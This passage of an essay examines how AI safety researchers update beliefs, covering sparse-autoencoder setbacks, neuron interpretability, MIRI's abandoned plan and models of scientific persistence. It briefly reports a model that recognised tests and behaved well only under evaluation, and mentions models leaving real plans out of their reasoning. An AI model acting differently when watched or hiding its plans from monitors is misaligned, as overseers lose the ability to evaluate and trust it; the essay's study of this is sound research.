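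The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its score was less than 0.003 lower than the original probe's on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower with the further training. A drop of 0.048 means that the new probe ranked about one pair of prompts in twenty in the wrong order, while the original got almost none wrong, so the SAE had lost information that the original probe used.

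SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. The latents showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have relied on question marks to tell the prompts apart. The team removed such patterns, which also helped the linear probe and so slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, had found that simpler methods could expose accidental patterns too.

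Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also gave weight to other groups' failures with SAEs and to the small number of convincing successes. Kantamneni's group had tested SAE classifiers on many datasets and "really wanted SAEs to win". *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising early results repeatedly fooled them, and how the SAEs' advantage disappeared whenever they worked hard on the alternative method.

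The DeepMind team decided to give basic SAE research less priority. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and said it might return to the basic research if somebody made progress on the method's main flaws. It also suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the test wasn't really about SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers. The prediction also depended on classifiers generalising better when they use only a few sensible concepts, which is the problem Duhem described. Smith and colleagues had admitted they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should win. The loss of information in the rebuilt activations is harder to explain away, since it doesn't depend on that assumption about classifiers. Marks also thought people should lower their opinion of interpretability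 in general when a non-interpretability method beats an SAE.

How much the result should change someone's work depends on what they wanted from SAEs. Marks had treated them as a rough way of grouping activations, and could go on doing so. But he accepted that many others probably did have "a big update to make", because they had hoped for a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts, which they could use to check that the model was safe.

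### From reverse-engineering to useful tasks

Around the end of November 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Instead, it would pick a problem that matters for making AGI safe, find a task on today's models that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers could still follow their curiosity, but they would aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that could show whether they had learned anything.

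One influence was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations while it ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers had spent years developing, did no better than this crude method.

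Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations without knowing whether this made them useful. Later evidence suggests that reconstruction quality was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

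Other researchers kept using SAEs but narrowed their expectations. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are weak when people already know which concept they want to detect or change, but especially good at finding concepts nobody had thought of. This claim fits both the failures and the successes, but it is much narrower than the original one. Researchers also arrived at it after seeing the results, so it needs new tests. Anthropic was still publishing new SAE designs in its *Circuits Updates* in June 2026.

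Google DeepMind described reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, but argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more by working on something else. Less than a year later, reverse-engineering began to look more promising.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

The DeepMind team's tests of the tool provided little evidence on whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing a language model's computations. If so, researchers have less reason to train an SAE first.

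The challenge became widely known in October through Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view as a co-author of the 2020 paper that introduced superposition through a car detector in InceptionV1. He now thinks he and his co-authors misread their evidence. They had seen the car feature spread into a set of dog neurons and concluded that the network was storing it there for later use. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

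Cammarata also re-examined the cat and car neuron. He decided within seconds that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car share. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also fires for the corner of a pool table and that round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

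He attributes most such cases to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron learns to detect related features during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He retrained a version of InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and data. In its last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

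For language models, he relied on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these "poles" have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that these figures do not measure the same thing. The model, the tools and the standard all changed. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a better comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The network hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise must come from better tools or a looser standard. Sampling error explains little of it, since the margin of error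 for 500 neurons is about four percentage points. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included.

Two later studies used methods that depend less on one person's judgement. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-layer neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

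In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the John who is credited with the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence against the most pessimistic picture, though the figure covers only unrelated concepts contributed at the same moment.

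Defenders of the older view do not deny that neurons have become easier to read. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture. He thought Cammarata used too loose a definition of a single meaning and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. He also worries that researchers could understand most of what each neuron does and still miss a dangerous plan that depends on an odd combination of harmless-looking neurons. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Goodfire sells interpretability and Nanda's team had recently moved away from the ambitious version of it.

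*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tests whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Someone who wants to follow every step of a large model's reasoning therefore has more neurons to interpret, even if each one is clear.

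Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between. She expects no superposition in the neurons, because the interference would cause too much noise, but she expects something like it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, where the need to save space is much greater. Google DeepMind's SAEs were applied to the residual stream, so they could have had something to untangle even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

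Readable neurons also have to pass the test that SAEs failed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and required no training.

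### MIRI gives up a plan

Agent foundations began with questions about ideal reasoning. How should an agent assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove? How can it reason about a world that contains it? How can it trust a successor smarter than itself? MIRI's best-known result, logical induction (2016), answers the first question with a method that no efficient betting strategy can exploit for unlimited profit.

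Yudkowsky compared this work to discovering the laws of motion before aiming a rocket at the Moon. It assumed that the builders of advanced AI would understand the system well enough to apply such a theory, though they wouldn't have to write it by hand in formal logic. It also assumed that there would be time to finish the theory. Deep learning made both assumptions doubtful. Its developers choose a training procedure that produces a working system whose internal structure nobody designed, and they were making faster progress than the theorists.

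In November 2018, Soares described new research that MIRI had begun the year before, alongside its work on agent foundations. Part of it looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce errors. MIRI responded to the gap between its theory and actual AI by looking for another way to build AI, one that people could understand from the start. It also decided to keep most of its new results private by default, partly because they might help others build dangerous systems sooner.

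In December 2020 MIRI announced that this effort had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, and they had no replacement ready. MIRI's next full strategy, in January 2024, put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Without such an agreement, MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year the agent foundations team left MIRI, while a new team worked on the technical side of governing AI.

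MIRI became more alarmed as it lost confidence in its plan. This is consistent if the plan was a reason for hope, though it can look like a refusal to learn. Suppose someone thinks that catastrophe is 90% likely unless a research programme succeeds, and gives the programme a 20% chance of preventing it. Their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 72%. If the programme's chance of success falls to 2%, that estimate should rise to 88%.

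That calculation keeps the 90% fixed, but whether it should depends on why the programme failed. If the problem was simply too hard for the time available, the danger is as great as before and there is one fewer way to avoid it. The theory may instead have failed because real AI systems are unlike the ideal agents it described. In that case people should put less trust in anything else they inferred from those ideal agents, including the expectation that a capable AI will relentlessly pursue a single goal. For the 90% to stand, Yudkowsky's newer argument, that developers can't put values into a trained system by hand, would have to support whatever part of that figure rested on those inferences.

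### What to stop, keep and publish

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to steadily improve SAE reconstruction scores, the work that depended most on the doubtful premise, and kept the uses of SAEs that had held up against simpler methods. MIRI had a harder choice because it had no such partial successes. It continued some agent foundations work for more than three years after the 2020 announcement, which was a reasonable hedge while nobody knew what would replace the failed effort. Such a hedge is cheap if it employs a few people who already have the skills, and it preserves a rival approach in case the majority is wrong.

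The two organisations differed more in how they reported failure. Smith and colleagues published informal notes that they didn't think would make a good paper. They gave the task, the baseline and the size of the gap, and said how much of their change of mind had other causes, so Marks could say which inference he rejected. MIRI deserves credit for stating plainly that its main effort had failed, but outsiders knew little about what it had tried. They therefore couldn't tell whether the ideas were wrong or only unfinished, and couldn't avoid repeating them.

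The delays are hard to compare because only some of the programmes met a clear contrary result:

| Programme | Contrary evidence | Changed work |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs at Google DeepMind | The team's own tests, and Kantamneni's paper in February 2025 | Less priority in March 2025, and a broader change of approach by the end of November |
| Studying learned features instead of neurons | Arora and colleagues, January 2026 | New neuron-based studies at Goodfire and Anthropic by November 2026, with the field still divided |
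| MIRI's research effort of 2017 | Slow progress, with no single result | No longer the main work from December 2020, and a new strategy in January 2024 |

Google DeepMind's team changed its priorities about a month after Kantamneni's paper, but nearly a year and a half after the 2023 Anthropic paper that made SAEs popular. The team had spent much of that time on a score that couldn't measure whether SAEs were useful. The cat and car neuron was a textbook example for six years before Cammarata, who had seen its images hundreds of times, asked what single thing it might be detecting.

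## Telling inertia from justified persistence

Inertia means keeping a belief after seeing evidence that, by the holder's own standards, should have changed their mind, while justified persistence means keeping it because the contrary evidence is weak, ambiguous or irrelevant. The two look the same from outside, so a long delay doesn't prove inertia. Cammarata could perhaps have looked again at the cat and car neuron years earlier, but the scientists who still expect a regional nuclear war to cool the planet may turn out to be right. A critic who accuses a field of inertia therefore has to find something that would be different if the field had good reasons for its belief.

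It also matters what has stayed the same. People can sensibly become less confident in a premise but keep a plan they based on it, or go on studying an idea they now think is probably wrong. Neither is inertia if they admit their belief has changed.

### Evidence that doesn't reach the premise

The simplest way to defend an unchanged belief is to say that the new evidence is about something else. For example, people argue that today's AI models are poor evidence about much stronger ones. Nobody can check that argument until the stronger models exist, so it is easy to abuse.

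One test for inertia is whether people judge evidence for and against their view by the same standard. Someone who dismisses good behaviour because the models are weak, but treats bad behaviour as a warning, needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that models can recognise tests and behave well during them, but this is more convincing if the person gave it before seeing the results. Likewise, a sceptic who thinks that exam scores reveal little about a model's real ability shouldn't treat failed exams as strong evidence that it lacks ability. Both should also be able to name a result that would count against their view.

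### When a plan should outlast a belief

A plan can be right even if its premise is improbable, because the possible loss is large. Suppose that a new AI system will cause $1 billion of damage if a certain premise is true, and none if it is false. For $10 million the developer can take a precaution that would prevent half the damage. The precaution is worth taking if

probability of the premise × damage prevented > cost

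If the developer's belief in the premise falls from 30% to 5%, the calculation changes like this:

| Belief in the premise | Expected damage prevented | Cost | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $150 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 5% | $25 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 1% | $5 million | $10 million | No |

The developer has lost five-sixths of its confidence but should still do the same thing, because the decision changes only when its confidence drops below 2%.

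Other decisions should change much sooner. If the same precaution cost $40 million, it would be worth taking at 30% but not at 5%. A precaution can also do harm, which Cremer and Kemp call response risk. Suppose the $10 million precaution has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage in some other way. That adds $20 million to its expected cost, and at 5% it is no longer worth taking. A field that has lost most of its confidence in a premise should therefore be able to name something it has cut, even if it keeps its main plan.

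The argument becomes an excuse when the stakes are so large that no evidence could change the decision. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's claim that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. With stakes like that, someone should drop the plan only when its chance of success is practically zero. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises to work magic in exchange for your wallet, and if the promised reward is big enough, handing it over has the higher expected value.

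Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should pass some threshold of plausibility before it gets much attention. People who work on AI risk usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. This is a reasonable reply from someone who puts the risk at 5%, though Cremer and Kemp think it sidesteps the problem. It also commits that person to naming a probability at which they would stop working on the risk. If they can't name one, their decision to continue doesn't really depend on the probability.

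Timing is another clue to whether someone's persistence is justified. If they argued for years that a premise was likely, and started saying that its probability hardly matters because the stakes are so high only after the evidence turned against it, the stakes are probably not what originally persuaded them. People who oppose restrictions on AI can do the same thing by claiming that its benefits are too great for any plausible danger to justify a delay.

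### Why a field may want a few holdouts

A research community can benefit when some members work on the less promising idea. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He imagines that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist believed and worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch theories as soon as they heard the result. Kitcher thinks this community would be badly run, because when the evidence is so evenly balanced, someone should be working on each theory.

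His model starts with a simpler choice, between two methods of solving a problem:

1. At most one of the methods will work. Each has a ceiling, p, which is its chance of success with unlimited staff.
2. With n researchers, a method's chance of success is p × (1 − e^(−kn)). The first few researchers add the most, and k measures how quickly effort pays off.
3. The community wants the highest possible chance that either method succeeds, which is the sum of the two chances.

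With 100 researchers, ceilings of 50% and 30%, and a k of 0.05, the chance of success is about 50% if everyone chooses the better method and about 74% if 55 choose it and 45 choose the other. But a community of ten should put everyone on the better method, because even the tenth person adds slightly more there than a first person would add to the weaker one.

Kitcher then asks how a community could reach a good split if nobody is in charge. Suppose researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Each person's chance is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As the better method gets crowded, some researchers can improve their chances by switching to the other. With the same numbers, they settle at 66 and 34, and the community's chance of success is 73%, almost as high as with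 the best split. Personal ambition can therefore help keep a field working on more than one method.

Some methods achieve little until enough people adopt them, so a researcher who switches alone gains nothing and a large community can get stuck on one method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A researcher who privately prefers a rival approach may stay with the current one because too few others would join. Offering to pay for a team could reveal whether this is the reason.

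Kitcher's version for theories is less kind to holdouts. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the stronger and weaker theory, which add up to 1, and let p now be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems if enough people work on it. Putting everyone on the true theory is worth u₁, putting everyone on the false one costs the same amount, and settling the question after a split is worth a smaller amount, u₂. A split is better if

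p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

When the odds are 55 to 45, the right-hand side is a tenth of u₁, so splitting is usually worthwhile. It rises to nine-tenths of u₁ at 95 to 5, where splitting almost never is. Kitcher had closely matched theories in mind, but the formula suggests that a premise whose probability has fallen to 5% rarely deserves much of a field's effort. Splitting is also less worthwhile when a field has to act soon, as AI safety may.

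History has examples of both inertia and justified persistence. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable, and other scientists abandoned the theory anyway. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how neural networks fell out of favour in the early 2000s because they were so hard to train. A small group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had championed them since the 1980s. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design was nearly identical to one LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000.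 People remember du Toit and LeCun because they succeeded, and most holdouts are probably more like Priestley.

### How much should researchers talk to one another?

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman explained how a field can drop a good idea too early even when everyone behaves sensibly. His example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers gave it up after 1954, when a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that bacteria could not live in the stomach. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified it decades later and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

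In Zollman's simulation, scientists choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. They begin with random opinions about both. In each round:

1. Every scientist gives whichever treatment they currently think is better 1,000 trials.
2. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. They update their opinions of the treatments by Bayes' rule.

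Zollman checked whether everyone in a group had settled on the better treatment after 10,000 rounds. This happened more often in groups where each scientist was in contact with only two others than in groups where everyone was in contact with everyone else. A wheel-shaped network, with one central scientist in contact with all the rest, came in between. In the fully connected groups, a run of unlucky results could reach everyone at once, and the whole group might then abandon the better treatment for good, because nobody gathers evidence about a treatment that nobody uses.

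Stubbornness can prevent this too. When Zollman gave the scientists very strong starting opinions, the groups in which everyone saw everything did best. But scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Variety helped when it lasted for a while and then ended.

Other philosophers doubt how far such models apply to real fields. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) criticises Zollman's result because the advantage of less communication depends on the model's settings, and researchers can seldom tell which settings describe their field. In the simulation, the treatments' success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so misleading results are common. Sharing all results is less risky when the difference between the options is clearer. The benefit of temporary variety is more robust, since it appears in many models.

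Kitcher acknowledges a different weakness in his model, which is that his prize-seekers have to know roughly how likely each method is to succeed. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model and prefer to picture research as an unknown landscape. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg explains that scientists in this approach learn where the good ideas are only by exploring.

These models justify a few holdouts who do different work from everybody else and still follow the other side's results, but they don't justify a majority holding on to a premise. The two camps in the nuclear winter dispute are uncomfortably close to Zollman's worst case, since both have firm opinions and they rarely work together. A useful holdout can also say "this is probably wrong, but somebody should check". Kitcher points out that this makes sense only for someone who is thinking about what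 the whole community will learn, not just about being right.

### Funders and founders

Some reasons for keeping a belief have little to do with whether it is true. A researcher who depends on one funder has a reason not to question what the funder believes, and junior researchers may defer to the people who founded their field. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp raised both worries about existential-risk research. They worked in the field themselves, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

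Their target was what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines three views:

- Technology should eventually turn people into something better than human.
- The best world is the one with the most wellbeing in total, so adding happy people makes it better.
- The far future matters so much that it can outweigh the needs of people alive now.

"Democratising Risk" (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that few people share the combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism behind the dominant approach to existential risk, and that this combination shapes supposedly neutral definitions. On Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. The paper also argues that the approach treats dangerous technology as more or less unstoppable and so neglects the option of not building it.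 It calls for separating the study of how people might die out from the question of how bad that would be, including a wider range of researchers, and giving ordinary citizens a say in which risks to take.

Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of two papers by Bostrom, the field's founder, compared with 24 for a paper that proposed a different framework. They took this as a sign of how much the field relied on him. The comparison is rather unfair, because Bostrom's papers, from 2002 and 2013, had more time to gather citations than the alternative, from 2018. They also report that Cremer's institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy.

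The paper's reception became evidence too. In a post published with it, Cremer and Kemp said the paper had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, and that they had lost friends and collaborators over it. Many reviewers were helpful, but some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified. Other people privately thanked them for writing something they would not have dared to write.

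The funders who replied welcomed the criticism. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and leader of effective altruism, the movement that provides much of the field's money, said he was sorry and offered to help fund more of it. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against anyone, and a third commenter wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

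A commenter called Rubi said instead that the reviews were hostile because the paper was poorly argued. Rubi thought it covered too much and ignored obvious replies, such as the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp answered that a critique of a whole approach has to be broad, and that they had meant to list open questions, not settle them. Rubi replied that they should at least have dealt with the best-known counterarguments.

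Another commenter objected to Cremer and Kemp's account of an article by Bostrom on mass surveillance, pointing out that Bostrom had called for it only on the assumption that technology would otherwise very probably devastate civilisation, and had discussed its dangers. They replied that it mattered how readers would take the idea, because Bostrom had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Both points seem fair. A later commenter noted that Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, had originally been a co-author of the paper, which might explain why some reviewers thought it was an attack.

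The episode is good evidence that people in the field were afraid, but poor evidence that funders punished critics. The funders' assurances don't settle the matter either, because fear can silence people without anyone carrying out a threat. Cremer and Kemp also noticed that the reviewers who identified most with effective altruism reacted worst. Those reviewers may have reacted out of loyalty, or because they knew the counterarguments best.

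Fear and deference should produce different evidence. If people are afraid, their anonymous answers will differ from their signed ones. If they defer, the two will match, but many will struggle to give their own reasons, and their views will shift together when a leading figure's view does. Deferring to someone who knows more can be sensible, but it is a mistake to count one person's opinion as many independent ones because others have adopted it.

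It is harder to tell whether a funder rejects critics for being wrong or for being critical. One commenter on the post made the good point that repeated rejection would be better evidence of poor work if there were more funders and they relied less on one another's judgement.

### Why unusual ideas are bad for a career

Scientists don't need a nervous funder to play safe. Currie, a philosopher of science, distinguishes cold searches, which work methodically through ideas close to what researchers already accept, from hot searches, which jump to distant ones. He argues that modern science rewards cold searches for several reasons:

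- Other scientists in the field decide who gets money and who gets published, so it pays to please them.
- Funders want to know in advance what a project will achieve, which is hard to say about an exploratory one.
- Jobs are scarce. Only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post.
- A scientist who even considers a disreputable idea can lose their good name, which the philosopher Huw Price calls a reputation trap.

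Fitting new findings into an existing framework is often reasonable, but an example from palaeontology shows how it can protect a premise. For more than a century, researchers divided dinosaurs into a bird-hipped group and a lizard-hipped group and fitted new fossils into one or the other. In 2017 a new analysis produced a quite different family tree. Critics reanalysed the data and recovered the traditional tree, but with such weak support that the new one might explain the data just as well.

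Currie thinks existential-risk research needs hot searches more than most fields do, because the dangers are unprecedented and complex, and researchers may not have thought of the worst ones yet. He compares it to palaeontology, where scientists make progress with thin evidence by speculating freely and using whatever methods they can. He worked at the centre in Cambridge, so he stood to benefit from a more generous attitude towards its research. He also admits that his list of causes is speculative.

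AI safety fits his description only partly. Many of its researchers publish on forums and work outside universities, so journals and tenure committees have less influence over them. The field's dependence on a few large funders matches his description much better.

Career incentives and good evidence can both keep a premise in place, but a critic can tell them apart by counting the attempts to refute it. A premise that has survived because it is sound should have a record of failed attempts, while hardly anyone will have tried to refute one that has survived because challenging it is bad for a career.

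### Who joins, and what they are known for

A field can also agree on a premise because of who joins. Suppose 1,000 people study the case for a premise and 200 find it convincing. Half of those 200 join the field, and so do 1% of the others. About 93% of the field will then accept a premise that 80% of the people who studied it rejected. Nobody has ignored any evidence, but the field's agreement is much weaker evidence for the premise than it appears.

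Selection also affects doubters. Academics who think talk of extinction is silly seldom spend months studying it, so their consensus may partly reflect that many of them never examined the arguments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did study the arguments and hardly changed their views. The best check is to ask people who studied the arguments and then left the field or never joined it. If they mostly agree with the people who stayed, selection doesn't explain why the premise persists.

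People who are publicly known for a thesis have more to lose by dropping it. McDiarmid's study of psychologists and Rohrer's survey of scientists suggest that this affects what people say more than what they believe, but the researchers they studied had less at stake than someone who has written a book predicting catastrophe or spent a decade dismissing it. If reputation has an effect, there should be a gap between people who have published on a thesis and people who know the subject equally well but haven't, and the gap should shrink when they can answer anonymously.

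### Companies and sceptics

AI companies have an obvious interest in believing that alignment is tractable, since a company that thought otherwise would have to explain why it was still building more powerful systems. A company can come to hold this belief without pressuring anyone, because researchers who consider the work hopeless or wrong are less likely to apply, and managers can give more staff and computing power to problems that look solvable.

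Koch and Peterson show that money and measurement can strongly shape what AI researchers work on, though they studied methods, not beliefs about safety. In the 1980s the US government, tired of paying for rival theories that didn't deliver, pushed the field towards benchmarks, which are shared tasks with a single score. Benchmarks made progress easy to see, but they also made it safest for a researcher to take whatever scored best and improve it slightly. After 2012 that meant larger neural networks, which needed data and computing power that only big companies had. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance, because it guaranteed some improvement, while trying for an intellectual breakthrough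 didn't.

Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, and research on the rival methods stagnated. But they also stress that the monoculture was extraordinarily productive, and AI has kept improving quickly since 2021, when their history ends. Committing to larger networks served the companies' interests, but the companies were also largely right about what would work. A narrow field with a commercial motive therefore isn't necessarily mistaken.

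For alignment, the danger is that companies come to mistake what they can measure for what they need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% rate of misbehaviour looked like success until Anthropic's own researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The company deserves credit for checking this and publishing the result. Its employees also don't simply adopt a company view, since Leike and Hubinger both work there and differ a good deal about how hard the problem is. Better evidence would come from asking people for their estimates before, during and after their time at a company, and from seeing whether bad test results ever delay a product.

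Sceptics have professional commitments too. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award for earlier work on a rival to neural networks, and in their speech they compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. LeCun replied angrily that sticking to methods just because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Koch and Peterson report that leading researchers now widely accept the comparison to alchemy, but LeCun was right about which methods worked better. All three had professional reasons for their positions, and those reasons don't show which of their claims were correct.

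Scientists who work on a technology are also under pressure to play down its dangers. Currie observes that they take a professional risk by raising the possibility of an existential threat, since a technology that starts to look illegitimate can quickly lose funding and new researchers. An AI safety organisation faces the opposite pressure, because good news about alignment makes its work look less urgent.

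Statements against the speaker's own interests deserve the most attention. Suppose a company would call its model safe 95% of the time if the model was safe, and 80% of the time if it wasn't. The announcement would then be weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A company's report of a serious failure, or a safety organisation's report of unexpected progress, is usually stronger evidence.

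### A checklist for any field

1. Has the belief stayed the same, or only the plan or the research? Ask for probabilities then and now.
2. Did its holders say in advance what evidence would count, and do they treat welcome and unwelcome results alike?
3. If they appeal to high stakes, at what probability would they give up the plan, and what have they already cut?
4. If they say that a field needs holdouts, are they a small minority, and do they still follow the other side's results?
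5. Do anonymous answers match signed ones?
6. Can people explain the premise in their own words, or do they mostly cite the same few figures?
7. Who has seriously tried to refute the premise, and what happened to their funding and careers?
8. What do people believe who studied the arguments and then left or never joined?
9. Who has recently said something about the premise that was against their own interest?

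## Committing in advance to an update rule

People can be more honest about what would change their minds if they say it before they know what has happened. An update rule is a written commitment to change a belief or a plan by a stated amount if a stated event occurs. Popper wanted scientists to say in advance what would refute their theories, but most evidence about AI only strengthens or weakens a premise, so the author of an update rule also has to say by how much.

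A usable rule has six parts:

- an observation that other people can check;
- a date on which they will check it;
- a threshold that separates one result from another;
- the size of the change in belief that each result calls for;
- a judge who decides which result occurred;
- a consequence, meaning what the author will then do differently.

Someone who writes "I'd worry less if models went on behaving well" has described only roughly what evidence would change their view. Without a date, they can wait forever, and without a threshold, they can always decide that models haven't behaved well enough.

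Committing to change a belief is separate from committing to change the plan based on it, because the plan may still make sense after the belief is given up. An organisation may also drop a plan because its competitors or finances have changed, while still holding the belief behind it.

### Finding the premises that need a rule

Nobody can write a rule for every premise. Around 1990, while helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead, RAND developed a method for finding the ones that matter. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) set it out in *Assumption-Based Planning*:

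1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including unstated ones. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
2. Choose a time horizon, and look for plausible events within it that would make an important assumption fail.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to prevent the failure, or to bring it about if it would be welcome.
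5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In a later book with the same title, Dewar called the assumptions that come out of the second step "load-bearing" and "vulnerable".

The Army had long assumed, for example, that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this assumption could have failed. The Soviet threat could have disappeared, an enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Americans to leave, or American public opinion could have forced a withdrawal. The threat did disappear, though planners wouldn't have picked that as the most likely of these. Planners using the method therefore consider what could happen without trying to predict what will, and Dewar and colleagues advise against ruling out unlikely failures too early.

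To stop people extrapolating from the news, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and now had to guess the Army's role. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions revealed which changes they thought might matter, such as whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. AI safety researchers could try the same exercise with a much shorter period. A researcher who asks whether developers can still learn a model's plans from its written reasoning is probably relying on the premise that they can. A signpost for that premise might be a test in which models often leave their real plans out of their reasoning. A shaping action would be to avoid training that encourages this, and a hedging action would be to develop monitoring methods that don't depend on what models write.

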